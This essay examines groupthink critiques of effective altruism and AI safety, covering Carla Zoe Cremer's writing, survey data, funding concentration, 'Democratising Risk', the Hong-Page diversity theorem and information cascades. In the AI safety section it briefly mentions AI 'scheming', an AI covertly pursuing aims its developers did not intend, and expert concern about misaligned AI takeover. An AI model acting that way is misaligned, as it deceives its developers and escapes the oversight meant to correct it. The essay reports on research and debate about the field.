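# Groupthink critiques of the AI safety and effective altruism communities

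## What is the charge, and why would these communities come to think alike?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. It formed around Oxford philosophers at the end of the 2000s, and its early members gave mostly to cheap, well-tested health programmes such as malaria nets. Many of them later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and turned to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Advanced artificial intelligence is now among the risks that worry them most.

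The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It began separately from EA. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, before EA had a name, and academics such as Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley later brought the subject to a wider audience. The two communities now share many, but not all, of their people and funders. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, EA accounts for only a small part of the world's work on global health but dominates AI safety, partly because effective altruists took up the problem so early. The overlap has probably shrunk as university computer science departments have become interested in AI safety.

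Since about 2020, critics, many of them insiders, have argued that people in these communities agree with one another for bad reasons, a problem usually called groupthink. They say members depend on the same few funders, recruit like-minded people, trust a small number of leaders and discount what outsiders tell them.

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, gave "groupthink" its technical sense in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a book about foreign-policy disasters such as the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs. He held that a group is prone to bad decisions when its members prize belonging to it, when it hears little outside advice, and when its leader makes a preferred answer known early. Members then value agreement over critical appraisal, so they keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and stop looking for alternatives. Experiments have given the model mixed support.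 When Matie Flowers tested it in 1977, teams under directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and drew on fewer facts, as Janis predicted, but cohesion, the factor he put first, made no difference. Janis was also writing about small committees under pressure, so his model fits a grantmaking board better than it fits EA as a movement of thousands of people in many countries. For the movement as a whole, "epistemic monoculture" is closer to what most critics mean. The term describes a community whose members share so many assumptions, sources and methods that they are likely to make the same mistakes.

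### Three claims in one word

People who accuse a community of groupthink usually claim that its members are alike, that their agreement has social causes, and that what they agree on is false. Critics and defenders often wrongly treat evidence about one of these claims as settling the others.

People in a community can be alike and agree without social causes being the reason they agree. Geologists have similar schooling and vocabulary, and nearly all of them accept plate tectonics, but the measurements would have led them to it anyway. A belief can also have social causes and still be true. Most people believe that the Earth orbits the Sun because a teacher told them so. But social causes do make agreement weaker evidence. If a hundred people hold a view because one persuasive person holds it, their agreement is little more evidence than that person's opinion alone, and an outsider should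 look at the reasons for the view instead.

"Social causes" also covers two processes that need different evidence. A group may select people who already hold a belief, in which case it will be unanimous without anyone having changed their mind. Or it may influence people after they join. A one-time survey cannot distinguish selection from influence.

### How agreement could feed on itself

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer drew on five years' experience in EA to write an early and detailed account of why the movement might drift into uniformity. She posted it on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, under the title "Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists". Here, value-alignment means sharing EA's values and outlook, not aligning AI systems. Cremer found the term in many EA documents but no concise definition in any of them. Depending on the document, it could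 mean supporting EA, sharing a worldview, or working on the problems that EA ranks highest.

Her argument starts from effective altruists' sensible wish to do the most good per dollar and per hour. Colleagues who agree on goals and methods spend little time arguing about them, so organisations look for agreement when they hire and fund. The same incentive exists in AI safety. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant needs checking, whereas with an acquaintance "it's just so much easier".

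Cremer then described features of EA's culture that strengthen the selection. The founders had similar backgrounds and philosophical views, and people tend to like those who resemble them. The movement is also hierarchical. A few central organisations hand out money, jobs and career advice, and staff move between funders and the groups they fund, so appointments perpetuate the outlook of those at the top. In her account, members also revered certain thinkers for their intellect, trusted them more than ordinary members, and trusted ordinary members more than academic experts. Somebody puzzled by a leader's decision therefore cannot easily tell whether they have found a mistake or missed the point, and if they speak up they risk being seen as someone who "doesn't get it".

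Minor disagreement therefore improves a member's standing, because it shows critical thinking and reassures everyone that the group can take criticism, while disagreement about foundations damages it. People who fit badly leave or never join, so the remaining members are more alike and the next round of selection is narrower. Outside critics get a hearing only if someone influential inside finds their point plausible enough to pursue, and there are fewer such people after each round. As a result, errors stay uncorrected even if everyone acts in good faith.

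Cremer distinguishes three kinds of assumption to explain which errors would last longest. An explicit assumption is one that members have examined and consciously accepted, such as that one should maximise the expected value of one's actions. An implicit assumption is one that members know has alternatives but have never examined properly. A mute assumption is one that they do not recognise as an assumption at all. Her examples of unexamined beliefs common in EA included transhumanism (roughly, the hope of using technology to surpass human limits), confidence in technical fixes, the supreme usefulness of intelligence, and a preference for working through elites. Internal debate can expose implicit assumptions, but errors that rest on mute ones would last longest, because exposing them generally takes somebody who does not share the assumption, and selecting for value-alignment keeps such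 people out.

Cremer's evidence was her own observations, some survey data, a few admiring posts, and conversations with members who said they kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. She called the patterns "observed tendencies, not consistent phenomena" and did not claim to know how strongly the mechanism operated. The mechanism is hard to test because the theory predicts that effective altruists will welcome criticism that threatens nothing. Many readers praised her post, which looks like evidence against the theory, but a defender can always say that any criticism effective altruists applaud is shallow. A fair test would need a criticism that both sides accept as fundamental, and a record of what the critic lost by making it.

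Commenters conceded many points, especially about deference to leaders and the credence that members gave to their peers' non-expert research. They disagreed over the trend and the standard of comparison. One thought that EA tolerated dissent far better than almost any other subculture and had become better at correcting its course. Another noted that machine learning and academic philosophy also treat their pioneers with awe. Cremer replied that she considered the habits unsuited to EA's goal and had never thought them abnormal. A further commenter questioned the goal itself, suggesting that the longtermist part of EA was more like an interest group for the future than a body deciding humanity's course, and that efficiency seemed good for an interest group.

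The claim of improvement rested on personal impression, as did Cremer's claim of decline. It also came from people who had stayed, and anyone who had left because they could not speak freely was unlikely to have posted in the thread.

### How alike are effective altruists?

Cremer granted that data on cognitive diversity were sparse, and that looking alike is not the same as thinking alike. Her most striking figures were about ethics. In the 2019 EA Survey, a recurring poll of the movement, 81% of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories in which acts are judged by their outcomes, compared with 23% of professional philosophers in a separate survey. Most of the gap remains when the EA figure is compared with a newer poll of philosophers, reported in full in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

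| Accept or lean towards | Effective altruists, 2019 | Philosophers, 2009 | Philosophers, 2020 (that view alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 81% | 23% | 31% (21%) |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 3% | 25% | 32% (20%) |
| Virtue ethics (character) | 7% | 18% | 37% (25%) |

PhilPeople warns against comparing the 2020 results with those of 2009 because the populations and parameters differ, so the rise from 23% to 31% can't be read as a trend. In 2020, philosophers could also endorse several views at once. A third of them gave some other answer, whereas the EA Survey offered four preset options, which may exaggerate the contrast between philosophers and effective altruists. The comparison also still appears to rest on effective altruist data from 2019. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* lists normative ethics among the topics covered in previous surveys.

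Even allowing generously for all this, effective altruists are far more uniform in their ethics than philosophers are. Cremer offered two explanations for this. Either consequentialism is correct and effective altruists are better at seeing it, or something else, such as pre-selection, a shared reading list or groupthink, produced the convergence. Pre-selection looks like the simplest explanation. A movement devoted to doing as much good as possible will attract people who already think that outcomes are what matter, as one commenter roughly argued. That would account for much of the 81% even if no one deferred to anyone else. The comparison with philosophers also doesn't settle who is right, because Bourget and Chalmers write in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, their report on the 2020 results, that it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

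The 2024 EA Survey drew 2,078 respondents, of whom 69% were men and 75% were white. Their average age was 32. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and under 5% on the right. Nearly half were vegan or vegetarian, and among those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one in the world's top 25. The shares of men and white respondents have fallen slowly, and the average age has risen. In 2014, 76% of respondents were men and the average age was 27, and in 2018, 83% were white. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, and the survey team suspects that less engaged members are underrepresented.

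The same survey has rare data on how individuals' politics changed. Asked whether leftists had been leaving EA, the team traced respondents who had also answered in 2022. People on the left had dropped out of the data at about the same rate as people in the centre (77% against 74%). But of the 228 leftists the team could follow, 27% had moved to the centre-left, the movement's most common position, while only 2% of the centre-left had moved the other way. Influence within the group would produce that pattern, but so would growing older or a change in the wider political mood, and the survey had no comparison group outside EA.

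Shared ethics and politics have not led effective altruists to agree on where money should go. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, respondents gave their highest ratings to AI risks and to global health and poverty, two causes that rest on different kinds of evidence. Biosecurity and animal welfare came next.

### Money and culture in AI safety

In AI safety, the case for a social explanation begins with funding. The largest grantmaker associated with EA is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, estimated that it gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and the time of Transformer's article, shortly after the name change. A small circle of EA-aligned donors also pays for much of the training of new researchers. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder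 of "meta" charities, which work one step removed from direct impact, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. The same update lists other funders active in pandemic or AI risks, including Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures.

A reliable percentage is harder to find. Readers of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a tally of published grants, pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, and that "EA funder" has no clear boundary. Such tallies also leave out AI companies, which now do a growing share of safety research themselves. So funding for independent, non-profit AI safety work is clearly concentrated, but how concentrated funding is across the whole field is unknown. Concentration also shows only that a funder could reward agreement, and finding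 out whether it does would require looking at particular grants.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday* in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, studied how the field reproduces itself. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the Overthink podcast, that the team began looking for who did AI safety work by examining the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They then analysed web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a student reads *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's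 2014 book, in a campus group, takes career advice from the same network, joins an AI company, and reads research on the network's forums. Members came disproportionately from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from physics and philosophy. Much of the forum research they built on had not been peer reviewed.

The study is good evidence that channels for shared belief exist. It is weaker evidence that they distort anything, because most academic fields have a canon, a career ladder and prizes, and Ahmed's team deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, out of its detailed analysis. The study also started from Future Fund grants, which skews it towards the part of the field closest to EA. Some of what Ahmed saw suggests that beliefs were not entirely uniform. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that computer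 science professors had taken Future Fund money as just another grant, and that people wearing EA merchandise would tell her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. The journal issue was itself somewhat insular, since its editors found papers by asking around among critics of AI and its contributors took part in reviewing one another's work.

Other researchers have raised the worry about specific findings. Transformer quotes a team that examined claims of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The team noted that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon, and said this created a constant risk of researcher bias and groupthink. They compared the work to ape-language research 50 years ago, when researchers read too much into their animals' signing. Specialists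 in language processing also complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, keep reinventing existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues.

Academics were also partly responsible for the community's isolation. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment work as "very fringe". People whom universities didn't take seriously had reason to build their own forums and funds, so their separate institutions alone are poor evidence that they wanted to avoid criticism.

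### How far AI safety researchers disagree

People inside the field disagree on several of its main questions, more than they would if the mechanism worked at full strength. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* draws on 17 interviews. Many of the experts named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. Interviewees listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally doubted that current work was on track to solve the problem or covered enough of the plausible approaches. They also knew their colleagues' opinions well, predicting very accurately which research directions others would find promising.

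The widest disagreement is between AI safety researchers and other AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation could arise because learning the arguments persuades people, or because people who already worry learn the arguments while those who find them silly stop reading.

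The most recent figures come from a February 2026 poll of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in the field. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. They agreed more about timing. When estimating the year by which there was a 50% chance of AI able to automate over 90% of job roles, the middle half gave dates between 2031 and 2036. They split over whether the community should spend more on misaligned AI takeover, its traditional central worry. Those who expected AI capable of this automation by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

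A critic in the comments called the exercise an echo chamber. He argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, and then presented the poll as what the field's leaders think. The organiser accepted that the guest list was selective, but said that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos and that the results showed a wide range of views. Another commenter listed groups with their own outlooks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and the circle around Yudkowsky's institute. An attendee judged that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. The critic guessed that the invited cluster made up perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. If that is roughly right, the field as a whole disagrees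 more than these 59 answers suggest.

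## What did “Democratising Risk” argue, and how was it received?

Cremer's 2020 post described how a community might come to agree for bad reasons. A year later, she and Luke Kemp examined what their own field, the study of existential risk, had agreed on. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the field had grown up around an unusual set of moral beliefs, that these beliefs skewed its judgements, and that some of its advice could make a catastrophe more likely.

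### The techno-utopian approach

“Democratising Risk” named the dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach (TUA) and traced it to three beliefs. Transhumanists look forward to posthuman lives, for instance with enhanced bodies or as digital minds. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they count the creation of a new happy person as a gain. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some decisions, the best choice is the one with the best expected effect on the far future. Someone who accepts all three beliefs will see a technologically advanced future full of happy beings as the outcome most worth reaching, and any permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe.

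The argument depends on very large numbers. Cremer and Kemp cite one low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp described the TUA as an ideal type and did not claim that every author holds all three beliefs. They found large parts of it in the field's best-known texts, including Bostrom's early papers and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. By May 2021, scholars had cited two of Bostrom's papers 1,046 times, compared with 24 for one of the few papers proposing another framework. These citations show which definitions scholars use, but scholars can use a definition without sharing its author's beliefs.

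Cremer announced the paper on the EA Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). One commenter answered that a far more ordinary outlook leads to most of the same priorities. Suppose somebody wants eight billion unenhanced humans to keep living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and weights future generations at 1% of the present one. With lifetimes of 80 years, that future contains 1,250 populations the size of today's, so even at 1% it counts for over 12 times as much as everyone now alive. That makes preventing a likely catastrophe a high priority, but it doesn't justify pursuing one-in-a-trillion reductions in risk at the expense of living people, which Cremer and Kemp thought the TUA could lead to.

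Their evidence that the TUA is unrepresentative included the small share of consequentialists among philosophers and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men. Neither measures what the world's population wants from the far future, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how many people would accept transhumanist premises. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is more telling, because it would put a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

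Cremer and Kemp granted that an unpopular view can be true, but they objected to a small group relying on one contested view when its advice affects everyone. One commenter replied that majorities once held abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races, and that reformers such as Bentham were right to oppose those views. Another answered that Bentham had argued for reducing his own privileges, whereas the techno-utopian approach suits the billionaires who fund it.

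### Values inside the definitions

Later writers tried to define existential risk more neutrally. Ord defines it as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential", and others speak of losing a large fraction of the future's expected value. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that nobody can apply these definitions without first deciding what counts as potential or value. Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but a person who cares most about freedom or equality might not. (One commenter thought this example weakened their case, since nearly half of all children died in pre-industrial societies.) Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is, but people cannot tell what threatens their potential until they have some idea of what it is.

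Bostrom's older definition refers openly to technological maturity, so readers can at least see the values they are being asked to accept. Cremer and Kemp therefore proposed studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible societies. Researchers with different values can agree on whether humans are extinct, but not on whether humanity has fulfilled its potential. Several commenters accepted this, including one who found much of the rest of the paper unconvincing.

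### Hazards, bans and emergency powers

Disaster researchers distinguish a hazard, such as an eruption, from exposure (who and what lies in its path), vulnerability (how easily they come to harm) and response (the harm that countermeasures do). Cremer and Kemp argued that writers on existential risk look almost entirely at hazards, asking whether a given event could kill everyone, and so overlook how events combine. For example, if a war stopped a programme that cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, and the spraying stopped for long enough, temperatures would jump while the world was already in crisis. The spraying would not look like a threat to civilisation if it were assessed alone.

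Cremer and Kemp suspected that technological determinism explained this focus. People who assume that dangerous technologies will arrive regardless have little reason to study who builds them and why. Bostrom and Ord favour "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Cremer and Kemp wrote that it was unclear why this should be easier than a ban.

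A commenter called Rubi found that sentence egregious. Rubi thought the paper covered too much and skipped the obvious replies, and found it odd that about 20 reviewers, half of them chosen as likely sceptics, had not supplied a case for differential development. The case is that a single government or charity can pay for better vaccines, whereas a ban on a profitable technology works only if rivals comply. Another commenter doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up the advantages of such technologies without the kind of global governance that Cremer and Kemp distrust.

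Cremer answered that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad and that readers should treat the paper as something like a research agenda. Her point about differential development was that it lacked peer-reviewed support. She also thought that no other work in the field had to answer every hypothetical objection. Rubi replied that answering the most obvious ones would have been enough. Rubi was right, because readers cannot judge whether a case is unclear if they haven't seen it. Cremer and Kemp's example of successful restraint was also weak. They credited a 1976 treaty with curtailing research on weather as a weapon, but a commenter who checked their source found that it also described serious technical obstacles.

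Cremer and Kemp's gravest warning was about emergency powers, which governments often take in a crisis and later keep. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the nuclear threat led it to let one person order a nuclear strike. Fear of extinction could be used to justify even greater powers than these. As an example of a scholar making that case, they cited Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they said "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems".

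Commenters objected that Bostrom's argument is conditional. He argues that if technological progress makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, extreme surveillance and policing would be among the few ways to avoid it. He was unsure whether the condition held, and he warned that such a system could entrench despots. Cremer replied that what mattered was how readers would take the work. Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and in a popular version he urged influential readers to consider such changes. Her reply supports the paper's warning about misuse, which does not depend on what Bostrom intended, but “Democratising Risk” still misstates his position by leaving out his condition.

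### Does diversity trump ability?

Cremer and Kemp proposed bringing researchers with different values and disciplines into the field, and putting its policy recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They argued that this would be fairer to the people who bear the risks, restrain extreme measures, and produce more accurate judgements. They based the claim about accuracy on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004.

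Hong and Page imagine a finite set of solutions to a problem, each with a value, and a pool of problem-solvers who all rank the solutions the same way. Given a starting point, each solver moves to a solution at least as good and stops when her method finds nothing better. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. Hong and Page assume that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, that for every other solution somebody in the pool can improve on it, and that one solver has the highest average score. They then draw solvers at random, allowing repeats, and prove that, with probability one, there are team sizes at which a random team does better than a team of the best individuals from a larger draw.

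To see why, suppose four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann gets from 1 or 2 to 4, but can't improve on 3. Bob gets from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, but can't improve on 2. Across the four starting points, Ann averages 3.75 and Bob 3. A team of Anns stays at 3 whenever it starts there, while a team of one Ann and one Bob always reaches 4. Similarly, in the general proof, the top performers in a large enough draw are all copies of the single best solver, whereas a large random team contains every type in the pool.

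Cremer and Kemp stated Hong and Page's result much more broadly than it was proved: "Accuracy gains from diversity trump gains from improving individual accuracy." Hong and Page proved this only for some team sizes, under their assumptions.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore extended the idea to democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking a future political problem will require, and that a larger group is likely to contain more of them. Deliberation lets citizens build on one another's ideas, and majority voting then cancels out many individual errors. Over many decisions, an inclusive democracy should therefore do better than rule by a wise few. The argument requires that larger groups bring useful diversity and that voters do not share the same bias. A commenter who had written a doctoral thesis on democracy thought that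 real voters do share the same bias.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem itself in 2014. She gave a counterexample to the original statement, which needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that the repaired theorem is trivial because it compares clones of one person with a group that already has all the necessary skills. She also attributed the results of Hong and Page's computer simulations to randomness, not diversity. Álvaro Romaniega, another mathematician, argued in 2023 that the theorem's assumptions guarantee the diverse group's success from the outset. He derived a theorem in which ability trumps diversity by changing those assumptions in ways he considered no less plausible, and concluded that Landemore's argument could not rest on Hong and Page's theorem.

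In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer gave a good reply to Thompson's point about randomness. He reran the simulations with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, and they outperformed random teams. But the same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that teams of top performers can outperform diverse ones when problems are less erratic, so that skill at one carries over to another. Whether diversity beats ability therefore depends on the problem.

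Hong and Page's model fits existential risk badly. Its solvers agree on which solutions are better, whereas Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about which futures are good. The solvers can also tell when they have found a better solution, which researchers estimating the risk of an unprecedented event seldom can. So the theorem gives little support to citizen assemblies on extinction. The arguments from fairness and restraint do not depend on the theorem, though the evidence for restraint is mixed. Cremer and Kemp wrote that democracies make war less likely, but a commenter pointed out that the well-supported finding concerns wars between democracies. Another noted that pandemic lockdowns, among the most illiberal policies in recent history, were often very popular.

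### The fear of funders

The announcement attracted as much attention as the paper. Cremer's post said that the paper was on its 28th version, had been read by more than 20 reviewers, and was the most emotionally draining paper she and Kemp had ever written. She wrote that many reviewers had engaged generously, but others had accused them of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some people, often senior scholars, told them that the TUA did not exist or did not dominate the field, and then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that the paper would offend funders. They worried that criticising central figures in EA would cost people grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

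Funders replied in the thread. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, apologised for what the two had gone through and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism of EA and longtermism. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and recently become head of the FTX Foundation, wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his funding decisions. A colleague added that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it wanted to fund critiques too.

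Fear of a funder can silence people even if all of this was sincere. A researcher who depends on one source of money gains little by publishing a criticism and could lose their career. If a later application fails, they may never learn whether the criticism was the reason. The head of an institute must also protect colleagues' salaries, and may be more cautious than any funder would ask. Each person who stays silent also removes a chance to see whether the funder would tolerate dissent. Cremer later suggested in the thread that Open Philanthropy might behave perfectly well while people lower down acted as though it would not.

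Rubi argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments, but admitted that it is hard to tell a bad criticism from one that merely contradicts the prevailing view. Rubi said the point was abstract and that the paper did not deserve a loss of funding, but Cremer took it as an insinuation about her and Kemp. A junior researcher reading the exchange could reasonably conclude that a funder might punish dissent while believing it was only maintaining standards.

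No one in the thread produced a case of retaliation, including a commenter about to join Open Philanthropy who had looked for one. He noted that Cremer's institute had received grants steadily, and that Kemp's was not in Open Philanthropy's database, so it had no funding from them to cut. Cremer agreed that she had not seen evidence to justify the senior scholars' reaction.

There is better evidence that the warnings took place. A commenter named Joey said he had heard similar advice several times from different sources. Another, Lukas, at first thought only a "cartoon villain" would say such a thing. After Cremer shared private information with him in a call, he concluded that people with standing in the field had discouraged publication because of funding. He added that the case had unusual features and that not every part of EA faced the same pressure.

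Cremer ended her post with a list of reforms, including breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and giving members more control over grants. A sympathetic commenter asked who could break up a private foundation and what whistleblower protection would mean across many separate organisations. Cremer did not answer in the thread. When others called a later list of hers vague, Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, replied that she had meant to start a discussion, that each organisation would have to work out its own details, and that she would gladly advise any that wanted to try. This is a fair answer about whistleblowing, but it helps less with breaking up Open Philanthropy, because only its donors could decide to do that.

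### Émile Torres's part in the paper

After publication, a commenter reported that Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become one of the movement's harshest public opponents, had claimed on Twitter to have co-authored a "penultimate version" of the paper. Cremer confirmed part of this, saying that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft and invited her to join them in December 2020. She said the collaboration with Torres ended because she and Kemp wanted a different tone and content, Torres had already published much of the draft as a short book, and working together looked likely to be difficult. She acknowledged that they also considered how effective altruists would react to Torres's name. The published paper cites Torres, and Cremer described it as an entirely different work from the early draft.

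Torres was therefore an original co-author, but Cremer's account does not support the word "penultimate". Commenters thought the omission mattered because Cremer had asked readers in the post to judge EA by how reviewers had behaved. Hostility towards a paper would be easier to excuse if a declared enemy had worked on it than if it came from two colleagues, and a reviewer's question about whether the authors hated longtermism would make more sense. Cremer said the reviewers she had described knew nothing about the early draft. Readers have only her word for this, as they do for most of what happened in private, but if it is true, Torres's involvement cannot explain the reviewers' reaction.

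### Halting AI, from 2021 to 2026

Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished *Democratising Risk* as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. They left the opening sections almost unchanged, even keeping the 2021 citation count for Bostrom's papers. In a new list of highlights, they describe the field as "currently dominated" by the TUA and criticise the approach for "an apparent commitment to technological determinism".

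That criticism had a good deal of support in 2021. Ord's book recommended research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development, and Cremer and Kemp noticed that the field was more willing to restrict dangerous biology than AI. When a commenter said that proposals to stop AI development were common in the community, another asked for a public example and got no reply. In December 2022, the AI safety researcher Katja Grace similarly argued that her colleagues had been too quick to dismiss slowing AI down.

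This criticism was out of date as a description of AI safety by 2024. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Russell signed it. Yudkowsky declined because he thought it asked for too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs. The EA Forum held a debate on pausing that September. Opponents argued that a pause would deprive safety researchers of the models they needed to study and push development towards less careful countries. In early 2024 Yudkowsky's institute made an international halt its main policy goal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built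 safely and strong public support for building it. The second condition is close to what Cremer and Kemp had wanted. By February 2026 a commenter on the Summit poll had listed pause campaigners as one of the camps.

The change also counts against one of Cremer and Kemp's suggested explanations, that the field might be unwilling to stop AI because AI is central to the techno-utopian future it hopes for. Yudkowsky is a transhumanist who has long hoped for such a future, yet he became the best-known advocate of a shutdown.

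## Do effective altruists and AI safety researchers defer too much?

Deference means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without assessing the reasons for it. People defer to doctors and mechanics, and deferring is often sensible in charity too. A donor with an hour to spare will probably choose a better malaria charity by following GiveWell, whose full-time researchers compare charities, than by reading the trials. Deference becomes a problem when many people defer to one another and then treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

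### How copying loses information

Economists call the extreme case an information cascade. Suppose people choose one at a time between two answers, one of which is right. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what earlier people chose but not why, and they follow their own signal when the evidence is tied.

The first person follows her signal. If the second person's signal conflicts with her choice, the evidence is tied and he follows his own signal, so their choices reveal both signals. If the choices differ, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. If they match, the third person copies them whatever her own signal is, because two signals outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from her choice, so he copies too, as does everyone after him.

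The first two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they disagree, the process starts over, so the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%, however large it is. A majority vote among 11 people who each follow their own signal is wrong about 8% of the time, and a vote among 101 almost never is.

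Nobody in the cascade reasons badly. A person relying on their own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, and copying roughly halves that risk. But copying hurts the group, which never learns what the later members' signals were. An outsider who sees a thousand people agree, and knows that they formed a cascade, should be only 84% confident that they are right.

Members of real communities can also explain their reasons, and listeners who examine those reasons can recover some of the lost evidence. But people often adopt a belief without learning the reasons for it, and then they can't tell which new facts should change it. If the original source changes their mind, people who heard the view through several others may keep repeating it.

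### How much should a member defer?

In *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), Joey Savoie, who co-founded the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, wrote that he often met highly involved effective altruists who had never investigated for themselves which cause or career to choose. He proposed that people should defer less as they gain experience, especially on questions that depend on values. He imagined two donors, John and Sally. John has read one book about EA and gives 10% of his income to charities that GiveWell recommends. He is right to defer because he has little time and a conventional goal. Sally has worked in the movement for years and knows of projects that most effective altruists have not noticed. Yet she gives to EA's central funds because she assumes their managers know better, so, as in an information cascade, others don't learn what she knows.

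Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, doubted that effective altruists deferred more than other people. He had spent time among graduate students and law students, and thought that they said "I think X" where an effective altruist would say whose opinion it was. Another commenter answered that effective altruism should be compared with the standards it sets itself. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that more people in the movement should defer less, particularly about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability). His original point still matters, because open deference does less damage than hidden deference when listeners who know that five people are quoting the same forecaster can count them as one opinion.

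The researcher Stefan Schubert thought that many effective altruists deferred too little. He argued that most people give their own beliefs far too much weight, and that effective altruists have corrected this only partly. He added that critics on the forum often forget that very able people have already spent longer on the question. When a commenter asked for examples, Schubert mentioned people working on causes he considered less effective, but admitted that readers with other priorities would not accept these examples. The examples therefore support his claim only if the movement's consensus is right, which the critics dispute.

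Savoie replied that Charity Entrepreneurship and FTX had both proved extremely valuable, though experienced people had advised against starting them. FTX collapsed in a fraud five months later, so that example now supports the cautious advisers. His better argument was that the hours an institute's staff have spent on a question are a poor guide to their reliability if the institute hired people who already shared its assumptions.

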